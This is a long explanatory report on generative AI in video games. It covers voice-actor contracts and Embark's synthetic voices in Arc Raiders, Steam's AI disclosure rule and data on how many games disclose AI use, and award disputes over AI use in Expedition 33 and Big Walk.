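The agreement doesn't cover non-union work, though California law offers some protection. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) explains that AB 2602 cancels a contract term allowing a digital replica to replace someone's work if the term isn't reasonably specific and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union, so a vague term can still bind a performer who had a lawyer.

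Studios abroad don't have to follow the agreement unless they sign it. Embark, which hired actors to train synthetic voices for *Arc Raiders*, is based in Sweden, a country with its own unions and employment law. The British performers' union Equity warned members about a casting job in *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026). In exchange for a single fee, the client wanted every right in the actors' recordings, for any use, forever, and planned to train a voice model on them. SAG-AFTRA's contract wouldn't let a company use such vague terms to get consent for a vocal replica, but Equity could only advise actors and agents on the risks of accepting.

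### The first year under the new terms

The AI clauses were due to take effect about three months after ratification, which would have been October 2025. As of early December 2026, there seem to have been no public reports of arbitration over them or of what companies had paid for replicas.

This silence is weak evidence that the clauses are working. Usage reports go to individual performers, and disputes go to private arbitration. Large games take years to make, so most of those released in 2026 were well into development before the rules existed. Companies may also be avoiding replicas because actors refuse or players would object, or they may be using them without any trouble. A performer who found an unauthorised copy of their voice would have good reason to complain publicly, so widespread and obvious abuse would probably have come to light by now. But misuse of movement data could easily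 go unnoticed.

The union has meanwhile tried to make human actors easier to hire for pitch projects. In November 2026 it introduced a contract covering trailers, demos and playable prototypes that developers make only to win funding, according to Kerr (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels*. Studios without a publisher often have almost no money at that stage, so a temporary synthetic voice is tempting. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, argued that professional actors would make a better pitch. The union may also benefit if a studio has already worked with an actor by the time it gets the money to cast the full game.

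## Synthetic voices in Arc Raiders

Many of the voice lines in *Arc Raiders*, an online shooter that sold more than 14 million copies in four months, come from text-to-speech software. Its developer, the Swedish company Embark Studios, paid actors to record their voices and then generated lines they had never read. Critics objected when the game came out in October 2025, and Embark later re-recorded some of the lines with actors. It still uses the software for the lines that change most often.

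### How Embark made the voices

Players in *Arc Raiders* search a ruined future Italy for supplies while robots and other players try to kill them. A player who spots something useful can "ping" it, which marks it for teammates and makes the character call it out. Virgil Watkins, the design director, said in PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders dev "in no way uses generative AI whatsoever"* that the characters can say all item and place names and the compass directions.

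Embark records an actor whose contract allows it to train text-to-speech software on the recordings. The software learns the actor's pronunciation and intonation from a set of lines. A designer who adds an item to the game can then type its name and get audio in that voice. A few hours of speech usually aren't enough to train such software from scratch, so developers tend to start with a model trained on many other speakers and tune it to the actor. In those cases, the actor's contract doesn't establish whether the other speakers agreed to the use of their recordings.

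Embark also had actors record dialogue, and it isn't clear exactly which voices were synthetic at launch. The pings were synthetic, and GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists* reports that some of the minor characters were too. Diana Gardner has voiced Celeste, who leads the players' underground town, since the start of development, but judging by her comments about the software, Embark has used it with her voice too. The audio director, Bence Pajor, said in a studio video in November 2026 that the team settled the final lines very late and tested earlier versions with copies of the actors' voices. GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges "Really Fair Criticism"* quotes the video at length.

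### Why updates matter more than the first recording

Recording the pings once would have been cheap. Suppose the game needs 1,000 names of items and places, and an actor gets through 300 short lines in a session, the number that the American actors' contract equates with one session fee. That is four sessions, or about $4,700 at the union's minimum rate. Even with six different voices, the fees would come to less than $30,000. Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, put the game's budget at about $75 million, as Kicevski (2026) reported in *How Embark says it made ARC Raiders feel like AAA*. (Embark's actors don't seem to have worked under the American contract, so their real fees may have been quite different.)

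Changes are more expensive. If an update adds 20 items, the studio has to bring back every actor and pay each of them for a whole session, which raises the cost from $3.90 to about $58 a line. It also has to schedule the actors, and renaming an item later requires another session. Pajor similarly said that Embark couldn't call actors in each time it changed a feature, and that the actors "would just go crazy" if they had to read every possible version of the pings.

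Text-to-speech suits a game that changes every few weeks much better than one that a studio finishes and leaves alone. It suits *Arc Raiders* less well than it used to, because the game now changes less often. Takahashi (2026), in *How ARC Raiders devs managed rollercoaster of hyper growth, player declines*, described a move to slower, larger updates after the number of players fell. There are now two major updates a year, according to a headline carried by Wccftech's *Embark Made ARC Raiders at a Fraction of the Cost*. An actor could record six months of new item names in one visit. Text-to-speech would still help while the team was trying things out, but speed is now a fairly weak reason to use it for the finished lines.

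The game designer Wiersma questions whether the pings needed so many lines. In most online games, a character says something like "Look at this!" and the item's name appears on screen. On this view, Embark used AI to solve a problem that its own design had created. Spoken names can help a player who is being shot at and may not have time to read, but many popular shooters do without them.

### The Finals

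Embark had already faced a smaller version of the dispute in October 2023, when it held an open test of *The Finals*, a shooter set in a game show. *Embark Studios' The Finals uses text-to-speech AI for in-game voices* (Carter, 2023) reports that the voice actor Gianni Matragrano found an old podcast in which two Embark audio designers said they used AI "with a few exceptions" for both the contestants and the commentators. The AI let them produce new lines in hours instead of months, according to PC Gamer's *The Finals uses AI text-to-speech because it can produce lines*.

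The company's spokesman, Sven Grundberg, then described it more cautiously in Axios' *Human actors helped make new video game's AI voices, studio says* (2023). He said Embark used real actors where it wanted "chemistry and conflict", and text-to-speech mostly for call-outs during the action. Some of the synthetic voices were based on professional actors and others on Embark employees who had recorded temporary lines. "With a few exceptions" and "a mix" are hard to reconcile, and the podcast is probably the better guide to that test version, because the designers weren't answering critics when they recorded it.

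Pax Helgesen, a sound designer and voice actor, had no objection to using synthetic voices as placeholders to test whether an idea worked. In 80 Level's *The Finals Uses AI Text-to-Speech to Voice Characters*, he criticized studios for treating voices as just another asset and leaving the placeholders in the game.

### The launch of Arc Raiders

Two years later, Embark's leaders denied using generative AI but also described using it. Watkins told PCGamesN that *Arc Raiders* "in no way uses generative AI whatsoever", but confirmed in the same interview that it had the same text-to-speech as *The Finals*. Stefan Strandberg, the chief creative officer, made a similar denial to Eurogamer. But that same month he said Embark didn't use generative AI "in other domains across the game", which implies that the voices did use it.

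The synthetic voices count as generative AI under any ordinary definition, because the software produces new speech on request. Watkins may have been thinking of the game's robots, which learned to walk by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. That is machine learning but not generative AI, and players have rarely minded it. PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders' use of AI highlights the tension and confusion* suggested that the denials are accurate only if "generative AI" means tools like ChatGPT, which learned from material that companies took without asking.

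Most critics loved the game. IGN, GameSpot and Game Informer all gave it 9 out of 10, but Eurogamer gave it 2 out of 5. Its reviewer, Rick Lane, praised the fighting and the unusually friendly players, but called the synthetic voices "abhorrent" ethically and artistically. 80 Level's *Eurogamer's 2/5 Arc Raiders Review Splits the Gaming Community* collected the reactions. Some readers pointed out that Lane had taken off most of the marks for the voices despite saying they weren't central to the game. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, said "political opinions" had no place in reviews. Others thought Lane was one of the few reviewers willing to be honest.

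The readers who complained of a contradiction are right only if a score measures just how fun a game is. Lane was also telling people whether to buy the game, and a reviewer can reasonably refuse to recommend a good product because of how the company made it. Readers who don't share the ethical objection would learn more from the text than from the two-star score.

Gfinity Esports' *ARC Raiders Is Facing Boycotts for its Use of AI Content* reported that some players called for a boycott. The call had no visible effect on sales of the $40 game, which in two weeks sold more than four million copies and drew over 462,000 simultaneous players. It later won Best Multiplayer at the Game Awards, and by March 2026 its peak had reached 960,000 simultaneous players, Unreal Engine (2026) reported. Nobody knows how many people stayed away, but if, say, 5% of potential buyers did, the loss would have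 been hard for Embark to notice.

The head of Embark's parent company, Nexon, made things worse by saying that people should assume every game company was now using AI. Xalavier Nelson Jr. replied "Skill issue" in a post quoted by Inverse, and said that his studio, Strange Scaffold, released about three games a year without it. Only about half of the respondents in GDC's next survey said that their companies used AI.

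### What Embark conceded

In December 2025 the actor Neil Newbon, who played Astarion in *Baldur's Gate 3*, argued that a studio which couldn't afford actors before release should go back and hire them once its game was a hit. Sales of *Arc Raiders* support his argument. If storefronts kept 30% of the $40 price, Embark would have earned back $75 million after about 2.7 million copies, leaving aside marketing, taxes and discounts. The game sold more than that within two weeks.

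Söderlund announced in March 2026 that Embark had re-recorded some lines after the launch. He told GamesIndustry.biz that "a real professional actor is better than AI", according to PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says a real professional actor is better than AI*. He didn't say how many lines the studio had replaced. Newbon was pleased and said "hats off to them", according to FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs deserve "props" for replacing AI voices* (2026).

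In October 2026 Embark announced that it had used full motion capture of Gardner for a new trailer and had redesigned Celeste to look more like her. Strandberg wrote in Embark Studios' *Bringing Celeste to life* (2026) that more characters would come to resemble their actors. A month later the executive producer, Aleksander Grøndal, said in the studio's video that there had been "some really fair criticism" and that there was no point in being defensive. Neither he nor Pajor promised to stop using synthetic voices for pings. Kicevski (2026) notes in *ARC Raiders Developers Address AI Voice Criticism and Explain Ping System Tradeoffs* that, according to Söderlund, the studio was still using licensed text-to-speech for pings in March.

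These concessions are nearly all about quality. According to ScreenHub's *ARC Raiders' AI voice acting is being replaced by humans*, Söderlund judged synthetic lines by whether they would pull players out of the game. A line that passes this test stays, whatever its effect on actors' jobs. Embark could therefore return to using more synthetic voices as the software improves without breaking its promises.

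### The lines sound worse

Söderlund agrees with this complaint, though the difference between synthetic and human voices is smaller than the reviews might suggest. The reviewer for Windows Central thought some of the dialogue was off but didn't suspect AI. A flat voice matters little when it says "north-east" but a great deal when a character is supposed to be grieving. Text-to-speech is also improving quickly, so objections based only on the sound will probably stop applying.

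### Other actors lose work

PC Gamer's launch-day article argued that most voice actors would happily be paid to read item names every month or two, and that this repeat work was now gone. Embark replies that it isn't replacing anyone. Briefly's *Arc Raiders Dev Defends Use Of AI Yet Again* reports that Söderlund told GamesBeat the studio doesn't use AI to avoid hiring people.

Who is right depends on what Embark would have done without the software. It might have used a generic "Look at this!" for the pings, as other games do, and then the actors lost very little. That defence doesn't work for the story dialogue, because Embark later paid actors to record some of the lines it had generated, so those lines were practical to record. Without Newbon and the other critics, the actors might never have got that work.

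Gardner calls the technology "freeing" because Embark needs her only briefly, so she can take jobs elsewhere. She said this in Embark's own video, which is a reason for some caution. Her view is sensible for an actor with other offers, but an actor without them would rather have the recording sessions.

Actors whom Embark never hired may also lose small parts to the copied voices, a worry that the Replica Studios deal had already raised. *Arc Raiders Is My Game Of The Year* (2025), an essay on the blog Creative Collaboration, argues that actors who sign away their voices also hurt their peers. This seems harsh on actors who need the money, but the effect is real, and Embark's contracts with its own actors cannot prevent it.

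### Consent when work is scarce

Embark's actors agreed to the use of their voices. Söderlund said some of them also received extra pay for it, and PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders has been cutting back its AI voices* describes one payment for time in the recording booth and another for licensing the voice for less essential lines. The actors were treated much better than the artists whose pictures trained the image generators.

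PC Gamer thought that finding actors willing to sign only proved the critics' fears right. An actor who refuses can easily lose the part to one who accepts. If most studios make the same demand, refusing means leaving games altogether, and signing then shows that the actor preferred the deal to having no job. People accept plenty of ordinary work on those terms, so this alone doesn't make the contract illegitimate. But unlike ordinary work, a voice licence can reduce the work available the next time the actor needs some.

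Consent would mean more if an actor could turn down the licence and keep the part. The American contract moves towards this by requiring a separate signature, but PC Gamer found no sign that Embark had worked with American union actors. Embark hasn't published its own terms.

### What Australian audio workers think

Composers and sound designers are in a similar position to the actors, often with less protection. *Musical Automation in the Australian Games Industry*, by Whiting, Oestmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people during the 2023–24 financial year, each lasting half an hour to two hours. Sixteen worked in game audio as composers, sound designers or voice artists. (The paper also gives this number as 17, but only 16 fits the total.) The others were seven developers and artists, one maker of audio software and two players. The paper sorts quotations from the interviews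 by theme and emotion.

The interviewers distinguished generative AI from automation that follows preset rules, such as a tool that shifts notes onto the beat. Nearly everyone accepted rule-based automation, and most found it indispensable. They were wary of generative AI, which they saw as a black box, and the audio workers were more pessimistic about it than the other developers. Most of the 26 interviewees expected it to replace jobs. The researchers reported that voice-over artists were already seeing much of their work "automated away".

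Many interviewees who preferred not to use generative AI said they would consider it if time or money ran short, and the games industry is notorious for long unpaid hours before a release. One person feared it would become "the fast fashion of art and of text". More than half of the interviewees thought that AI or automation left more time for creative work, but the question didn't separate the two, so this isn't an endorsement of generative AI. Some who were curious about generative AI were afraid to tell colleagues, much like the Californian designer in GDC's survey.

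The sample is small, and the tools have improved a lot since 2024. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, helped fund the research and has an interest in licensing. The interviews are still useful for the reasons people gave, which better software wouldn't necessarily change. One interviewee quoted in *'I can't be friends with the machine'* (Whiting, 2025) wanted collaborators who would "completely shake up" a project, and a more convincing synthetic voice doesn't help with that.

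Another interviewee, a composer who suffered from writer's block, would gladly have used software trained on their own music to produce something in their style. This is technically close to what Embark built from its actors' voices, but the composer would have decided when to use the software and what to keep. At Embark, the studio makes those decisions. The researchers recommend that anyone who agrees to a digital copy of their voice or work should control who uses it, where and for what, and that the company shouldn't be able to sell the contract to someone else. Under that rule, an actor like Gardner could refuse a particular line.

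## Steam's rule that games must disclose generative AI

Valve requires developers who sell on Steam to state whether their games contain AI-generated content, and it shows much of the answer on each game's store page. It introduced the rule in January 2024, after months of refusing some games with AI art. In January 2026 it rewrote the rule to exempt tools that developers use only behind the scenes. About half of the games released on Steam in October 2026 carried a disclosure.

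### From refusals to disclosure

In June 2023 an anonymous developer wrote on Reddit that Valve had rejected a game containing a few obviously AI-generated pictures. In replies reproduced by GameFromScratch, Valve said it would release the game only if the developer could confirm owning the rights to all the data used to train the AI. Hardly anyone who used a popular image generator could have met that condition. The developer reworked the art by hand until it no longer looked generated, but Valve rejected the game again and offered to refund the submission fee.

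Valve didn't confirm the story, but its statement in PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam* was consistent with it. The company said it didn't want to discourage AI and that its reviews were "a reflection of current copyright law and policies". Valve doesn't seem to have applied the standard evenly, since the developer had seen games on Steam that openly mentioned using AI.

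In January 2024 Valve changed its policy on AI so that it could release "the vast majority of games that use it", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. Valve added a section on AI to the Content Survey, a form that developers complete before Valve reviews their game. Developers no longer had to prove anything about training data and only had to promise that the game contained nothing illegal or infringing, which GameFromScratch described as shifting the responsibility onto them. The courts hadn't settled the question of training data in the previous seven months, so the change was mostly in how much risk Valve would accept.

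### Who owns what a generator makes

Valve was worried that AI art might infringe someone else's copyright. Another problem for developers is that they may not own the art themselves.

US copyright protects only works with a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office reviewed *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. It accepted that the author, Kris Kashtanova, owned the copyright in the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not in the pictures themselves. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the sole author of an image, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The Copyright Office also concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt, even a detailed one, doesn't make someone the author of the result, because too much is left to the system.

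People own the copyright in what they add. If an artist draws a monster and has a generator colour it, the artist's copyright covers whatever remains visible of the drawing. If the artist repaints a generated monster, the copyright covers the repainting. A studio that registers its game with the Copyright Office has to identify any substantial AI-generated parts and exclude them from its claim.

A rival could therefore take a monster generated from a prompt alone and put it in another game. The rival couldn't copy the whole original game, which would normally contain plenty of human work. Trademark law may also protect the monster's name if the studio uses it to sell products.

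The same rule applies to code. A studio whose programmers no longer write code by hand may own less of its software than it assumes, although it's unclear how closely a programmer has to direct an AI agent to count as the author. Studios can keep their source code secret, but this only helps as long as the code doesn't leak.

The copyright question that concerned Valve in 2023 is still partly open. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in favour of AI companies that had trained language models on books, though one judge did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. Those rulings don't bind other courts, and neither case was about images. A studio can also infringe copyright by accident if a generator produces something too close to an existing character.

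### What developers have to declare

Simon Carless, who runs the industry newsletter GameDiscoverCo, noticed the new wording of Steam's AI disclosure rule in January 2026. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes it. Valve acknowledges that many development programs now have AI built in and writes that "efficiency gains through the use of these tools is not the focus". The disclosure rule covers content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, story text and translations.

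Developers must disclose two kinds of AI content on the form, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. The first is content made with AI in advance, which Valve calls pre-generated. This includes the store page and marketing materials, so a game with no AI content still needs a disclosure if its trailer has some. The second is content that AI generates during play, which Valve calls live-generated.

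Steam does not require studios to disclose AI-generated images that players never see, according to 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI* (2026). If a studio generates 20 castles with AI and an artist then designs a different one, the studio has nothing to declare. Larian's original plans for *Divinity* would probably have been exempt too. The 2024 wording was broader. It covered anything "created with the help of AI tools during development", so a cautious developer might have declared the 20 castles.

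If a studio uses a generated stone texture on a castle's walls, it has to declare the texture, even if an artist retouched it. Valve then checks the texture for legal problems as it would check a hand-painted one. The studio doesn't have to declare the texture if an artist replaces it before release. But if the studio tells Valve it has nothing to declare and then forgets to replace the texture, it has unintentionally given a false answer.

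Steam's 2024 form listed code alongside art and sound, so developers had to disclose a code fix written by a chatbot. They almost certainly no longer have to. The current wording, "not the focus", is vaguer than "exempt", but Carless and most of the press took it to exclude coding assistants. Such a fix can still cause trouble outside Steam, as it did when *Big Walk* was up for awards. The exclusion also seems to have no upper limit, so a game coded entirely by AI agents would apparently need no disclosure if people had made its art, sound and text.

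Valve's demands are greatest for live-generated content, such as the replies of an AI innkeeper who talks freely with players. Valve's *Content Survey* guide requires developers to describe the guardrails that will stop the innkeeper from producing anything illegal. Players can report failures through the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of the game. Valve won't release games that generate adults-only sexual content live, because it considers the legal risk too great. The developer also has to pay an AI company for each of the innkeeper's replies, and Valve suggests recovering the cost through the price of the game, a subscription or small purchases.

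### What buyers see and how breaches come to light

Buyers can find the developer's description on the store page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", though they may have to scroll to reach it. In February 2026 a programmer released a browser extension that makes it easier to find. 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, notes that Steam's search still can't exclude games with a disclosure. At an event in South Korea in October 2026, Valve staff said they were working on the problem of low-quality games in Steam Next Fest, a festival of free demos, but would rather improve the shopping experience than restrict who can sell.

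Valve's reviewers compare the survey with the game before release. Valve confirmed in November 2026 that they check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use (The Dispute Index, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games*, 2026). Kerr (2026), in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*, reported that reviews were then taking up to 12 business days because so many games were arriving. Developers released about 90 games a day on Steam in 2026, weekends included. A reviewer can open each game and look around, but can't inspect every image in a large one. 80 Level described enforcement as lacklustre and doubted that Valve had ever policed AI use in developers' internal work.

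Players find most of the known cases of undeclared AI art. They are good at spotting it in popular games, but nobody may ever look closely at a game that sells 50 copies.

### Crimson Desert

The South Korean studio Pearl Abyss released *Crimson Desert*, an open-world adventure game, in March 2026 with no AI disclosure on Steam. Within about a day, players posted screenshots of in-game paintings that had the garbled shapes typical of image generators.

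Pearl Abyss apologised on 22 March. The studio said it had used AI for some 2D props early in development, to explore tone and atmosphere, and had always meant to replace them (Video Games Chronicle, *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art*, 2026). It took responsibility for leaving some in, admitted that "we should have clearly disclosed our use of AI", and promised to check every asset in the game. A disclosure appeared on the Steam page at the same time as the apology, according to *That is Egregious* (Carcasole, 2026).

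An update replaced the paintings just over a week after launch, according to Push Square (2026). Anyone who bought the game in its first days had paid for AI art without being told. Notebookcheck reported that Steam refused a refund to one player who had played for four hours, because its limit is two hours. That limit makes sense for players who don't enjoy a game, but it works poorly when they may need more than two hours to discover something that wasn't disclosed.

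The studio's explanation is plausible, since generating a few ugly paintings would have saved it very little money. But the disclosure form should catch this kind of accident. To answer the form accurately, a studio has to record which assets came from a generator, and it could have used that record to replace them all in time.

Mike Ybarra, the former head of Blizzard, asked why Pearl Abyss had apologised at all, saying AI would soon be in every game. The backlash doesn't seem to have deterred the studio. GamesRadar+'s *Despite Crimson Desert's AI backlash, Pearl Abyss is now implementing the tech* reports that in November 2026 Pearl Abyss told investors it was extending AI throughout its development process.

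Developers can also disclose more than Steam requires. Crystal Dynamics put an AI notice on the Steam page of its *Tomb Raider* remake but described the finished content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that if this was true, Valve's revised rule didn't require the notice. The studio could have avoided the backlash by reading the form more narrowly.

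### How many games disclose

Two independent counts show that disclosures have become far more common. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which covers nearly all public store pages up to early December 2026, lists 18,890 games with a disclosure. 松本 reports a Reddit user's analysis of about 63,600 games released since January 2024.

| Release year | Games with a disclosure (GaugeDB) | Share (GaugeDB) | Share (Reddit analysis) |
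|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 1.3% | not covered |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| 2025 | 3,891 | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| 2026 so far | 12,611 | 41.0% | 40.1% |

GaugeDB can't access the pages of adults-only games, which may explain some of the difference. In the Reddit analysis, the monthly share rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. The last increase came after Valve narrowed the rule, so it may understate the growth in AI use.

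(Video Games Chronicle's article on the new rules gives a much higher figure for 2025, nearly 8,000 games in the first six months. GaugeDB counts fewer than half as many for the whole year. The 8,000 was probably a total for all of Steam, which is how the site's article on *Crimson Desert* describes it.)

According to GaugeDB, developers released 19,400 games on Steam in 2025 and 30,745 in 2026 up to early December. Games with an AI disclosure account for 77% of the increase, within the 60–90% range that GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* gives for growth in monthly releases. According to the same study, almost none of the AI games make money.

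Popular games are much less likely to have an AI disclosure. Of the 2026 releases in the Reddit analysis, 47% of those with fewer than ten player reviews had one, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. Larger studios may put less AI output in their games, or they may be less willing to admit it. Washenko (2026) reported in *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* that only about a fifth of Next Fest demos had a disclosure in June 2026.

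Art was the most common use, disclosed for 63% of the games that reported using AI, followed by text and translation (30%), store pages and marketing (26%), music (21%), code (16%) and voices (7%). Only 3% generated content during play. If the 63% holds for 2026, about a quarter of the year's new games contain AI art. By contrast, only about 3% of GDC's respondents make final art with AI. Both figures can be right because GDC surveys people rather than games, and one person with an image generator can release several small games a year.

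These counts leave out developers who used AI without disclosing it. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, thinks the true share is almost certainly higher, because disclosure invites a backlash. Some of the growth could also come from developers becoming more honest rather than using AI more, and these counts can't distinguish the two.

### The case for labels

PC Gamer reported on a GamesIndustry.biz survey of people who work in games, in which 88.4% of respondents thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI. That is a much broader rule than the one Valve adopted in January 2026. GDC's November survey may have reached a different group, but if the two groups were similar, at least seven in ten developers who use AI at work think they should have to declare it. Developers interviewed for GamesRadar+'s *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right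 move* also backed Valve.

The composer Joris de Man argues that players have a right to know whether a game uses generative AI, according to The Dispute Index. Buyers who care about artists' consent or actors' jobs can't tell by looking at a game how the studio made it, particularly as the tools improve. A disclosure lets them decide whether to buy it, and people who don't mind AI can ignore it. It also helps studios that pay for human art, which would otherwise have trouble showing customers the difference.

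Some critics think disclosure labels don't go far enough. The animator Samuel Deats, who considers generative AI theft, also blamed "platforms who allow it". A label doesn't help artists whose pictures are already in the training data, except perhaps by reducing sales of games that benefited from their work.

### Sweeney's case against them

Tim Sweeney wrote in November 2025 that an AI tag made no sense for game stores, because AI would be involved in nearly all future production. In a June 2026 interview he called Valve's requirement irresponsible and said it made it much harder for developers to succeed. In October he compared the disclosures to "mandatory political essays". Sweeney has a commercial interest, since Epic uses AI heavily and runs a store that competes with Steam, but his arguments still deserve an answer.

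His first argument was that a label for any use of AI would soon apply to nearly every game, and would be no more useful to buyers than a notice that the developers had used computers. This was a stronger argument when he made it. Two months later, Valve addressed most of it by excluding tools that produce nothing players see or hear. Half of the games released in October 2026 still had no disclosure, so the label does distinguish between games. If nearly every game eventually includes some AI output, the developer's description of that output will become more useful than the disclosure heading. This is because a game combines art, music, text and voices, while a song or a book is mostly one kind of work, and buyers may object to generated voices but not to translated menus.

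His claim that labels hurt sales is plausible but hard to test. In the Reddit analysis, games with at least 50 reviews averaged 77% positive reviews if they disclosed AI and 83% if they didn't. The disclosures may have put some reviewers off, but many of the games that disclosed AI were probably made cheaply and in a hurry. Losing buyers who know how the studio made a game is hardly unfair to the developer, but it is unfair when buyers see the heading, assume that AI made everything, and skip a game with one generated poster.

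The comparison with political essays doesn't work, because "we generated some textures with AI" is a statement of fact, not opinion. Sweeney has a point that choosing which facts to demand is partly political. Steam doesn't ask studios about unpaid overtime, for example, though many players would also want to know about that.

The most serious problem with the rule is that it puts honest developers at a disadvantage. Suppose disclosure costs a game 10% of its sales and an undisclosed AI texture has a 5% chance of being found. Hiding the texture is more profitable unless discovery would cost more than twice the game's revenue. For a game as big as *Crimson Desert*, where the chance of discovery might be 90%, disclosure is more profitable if discovery would cost more than about 11% of revenue. Large studios therefore have a good financial reason to comply, and small ones have almost none. Yet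 small games disclose the most, which suggests that many developers follow the rule because it is a rule, or don't expect a label to cost them much.

On balance the label is worth keeping, and Valve was right to limit it to what reaches players. The 88.4% want the rule to cover more, but nobody outside a studio can check whether its designers brainstormed with a chatbot, and a rule that can't be checked would put honest studios at an even greater disadvantage. Valve could use the information it already collects to let buyers filter separately for art, voices, translation and live generation. This would help buyers who object only to certain uses, and keep developers who use AI differently from being grouped together.

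### Other storefronts

itch.io, a store popular with small independent developers, has gone further than Steam. McFerran reported in November 2026 that it had recently added an AI filter and was removing low-quality AI games. Its quality guidelines have had a clause against AI spam for more than two years. It has had good reason to act, since 松本 reports that the number of game pages created each day doubled from about 3,000 in early August to about 6,000 at the end of October, while downloads and purchases did not double. itch.io didn't say that AI was the cause. When someone asked, it replied "take a guess".

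The Epic Games Store had no comparable disclosure in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index, and Sweeney's later remarks make it unlikely that Epic will add one.

The big mobile stores have focused on content that AI generates while an app is running. Since 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output within the app. In late 2025, Apple added a rule that apps must get permission before sharing personal data with an outside AI service, which would affect a game that sends a player's conversations to a chatbot company. Neither rule requires developers to tell buyers whether a game's art was made with AI.

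Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo publish much less than Valve about how they vet games for their consoles, and their stores don't seem to have had a label like Steam's when Valve rewrote its form. *Crimson Desert* also came out on PlayStation, where players probably had to learn about the paintings from the news or by noticing them in the game.

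## Award disputes over AI in Expedition 33 and Big Walk

Steam lets developers use generative AI if they disclose it to buyers, but some game awards and jurors won't reward its use at all. In December 2025, the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* over AI-generated placeholder art. In November 2026, 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival (IGF) pledged not to vote for any game that uses generative AI. The pledge ruled out *Big Walk*, whose developers had asked chatbots for help with a few bugs. Both games contained tiny amounts of AI output, so they are good tests of whether a total ban makes sense.

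### A forgotten texture in Expedition 33

*Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 and sold millions of copies. Within days, players noticed newspaper scraps in the opening city that looked garbled, like AI images, and Sandfall replaced them. That summer, producer François Meurisse told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used some AI, but not much. Few people minded until December, when the argument over Larian's concept art led people to look up what other studios had said about AI.

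Sandfall then explained that some of its team had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make placeholder textures. Testers missed one in the released game, and the studio replaced it with the intended texture within five days.

The Indie Game Awards gave *Expedition 33* its Game of the Year and Debut Game prizes on 18 December, PCMag (2025) reported. The awards' published rules said that games "developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination". Two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes. They said Sandfall had agreed on entering the game that it had used no generative AI, then confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had. They accepted that the studio had removed the AI-generated art, but their rule covered how developers made a game as well as what was in it. According to The Escapist's *The Indie Game Awards stripped Clair Obscur*, Game of the Year went to *Blue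 Prince* and Debut Game to *Sorry We're Closed*.

The organisers had little choice under the rule they had written. Sandfall's entry is harder to excuse than the texture, because the studio had presumably known about the texture for months by then. Someone may have honestly thought a short experiment in 2022 didn't count. "Developed using generative AI" is vague enough to cover anything from a generated hero to an email that a producer tidied up with ChatGPT.

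The Game Awards, a separate and much larger ceremony, had named *Expedition 33* Game of the Year a week earlier. The Game Awards didn't withdraw the prize, although Demonxz95 wrote in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk* that it did.

### The jurors' pledge

Informa, the parent company of GDC, runs the IGF, one of the best-known competitions for indie games. A large pool of judges plays the entries, and smaller juries choose the winners. Nineteen named jurors, including the developers Austin Walker and Sam Barlow, published a joint statement on 9 November 2026, printed in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote'* (Plunkett, 2026). They wrote that the number of entries made with generative AI had risen significantly, and that the jurors and judges hadn't agreed on what to do about it.

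The 19 jurors listed harms to the environment, developers' and artists' income, users' minds, the reliability of information and the power of creative workers. They argued that these harms are the same whether AI generates a song, a drawing or code, and called programming "a creative discipline". They also expressed solidarity with developers whose employers make them use the tools. This is in some tension with the pledge, because a game made by those developers would lose the jurors' votes too.

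Kerr (2026), in *We feel responsible to push past defeatism*, reported that the jurors asked the festival to adopt an anti-AI policy. Jay (2026), in *Actually, it's about ethics in video games engine debugging*, quotes the proposed wording, which is narrower than the jurors' own pledge. The jurors pledged not to vote for a game that uses generative AI "in any capacity", but they want the festival to bar games "containing any AI-generated work". If a programmer asked a chatbot to explain an error message and then wrote the fix alone, the game would fail the pledge but could pass the ban.

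In *A Tiny Bit of AI Has Created a Big Problem*, Hawking (2026) reports Walker's estimate that about 50 people serve on the juries this year. An earlier festival had 46 jurors for six awards, or nearly eight each. If the 19 signatories were spread evenly, three would sit on each jury of eight, and a game with any AI in it would need the votes of all five other jurors to win a majority. But nobody outside the festival knows how the signatories are distributed, and some jurors told their colleagues they were afraid to sign because it might hurt their careers.

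### What House House asked the chatbot

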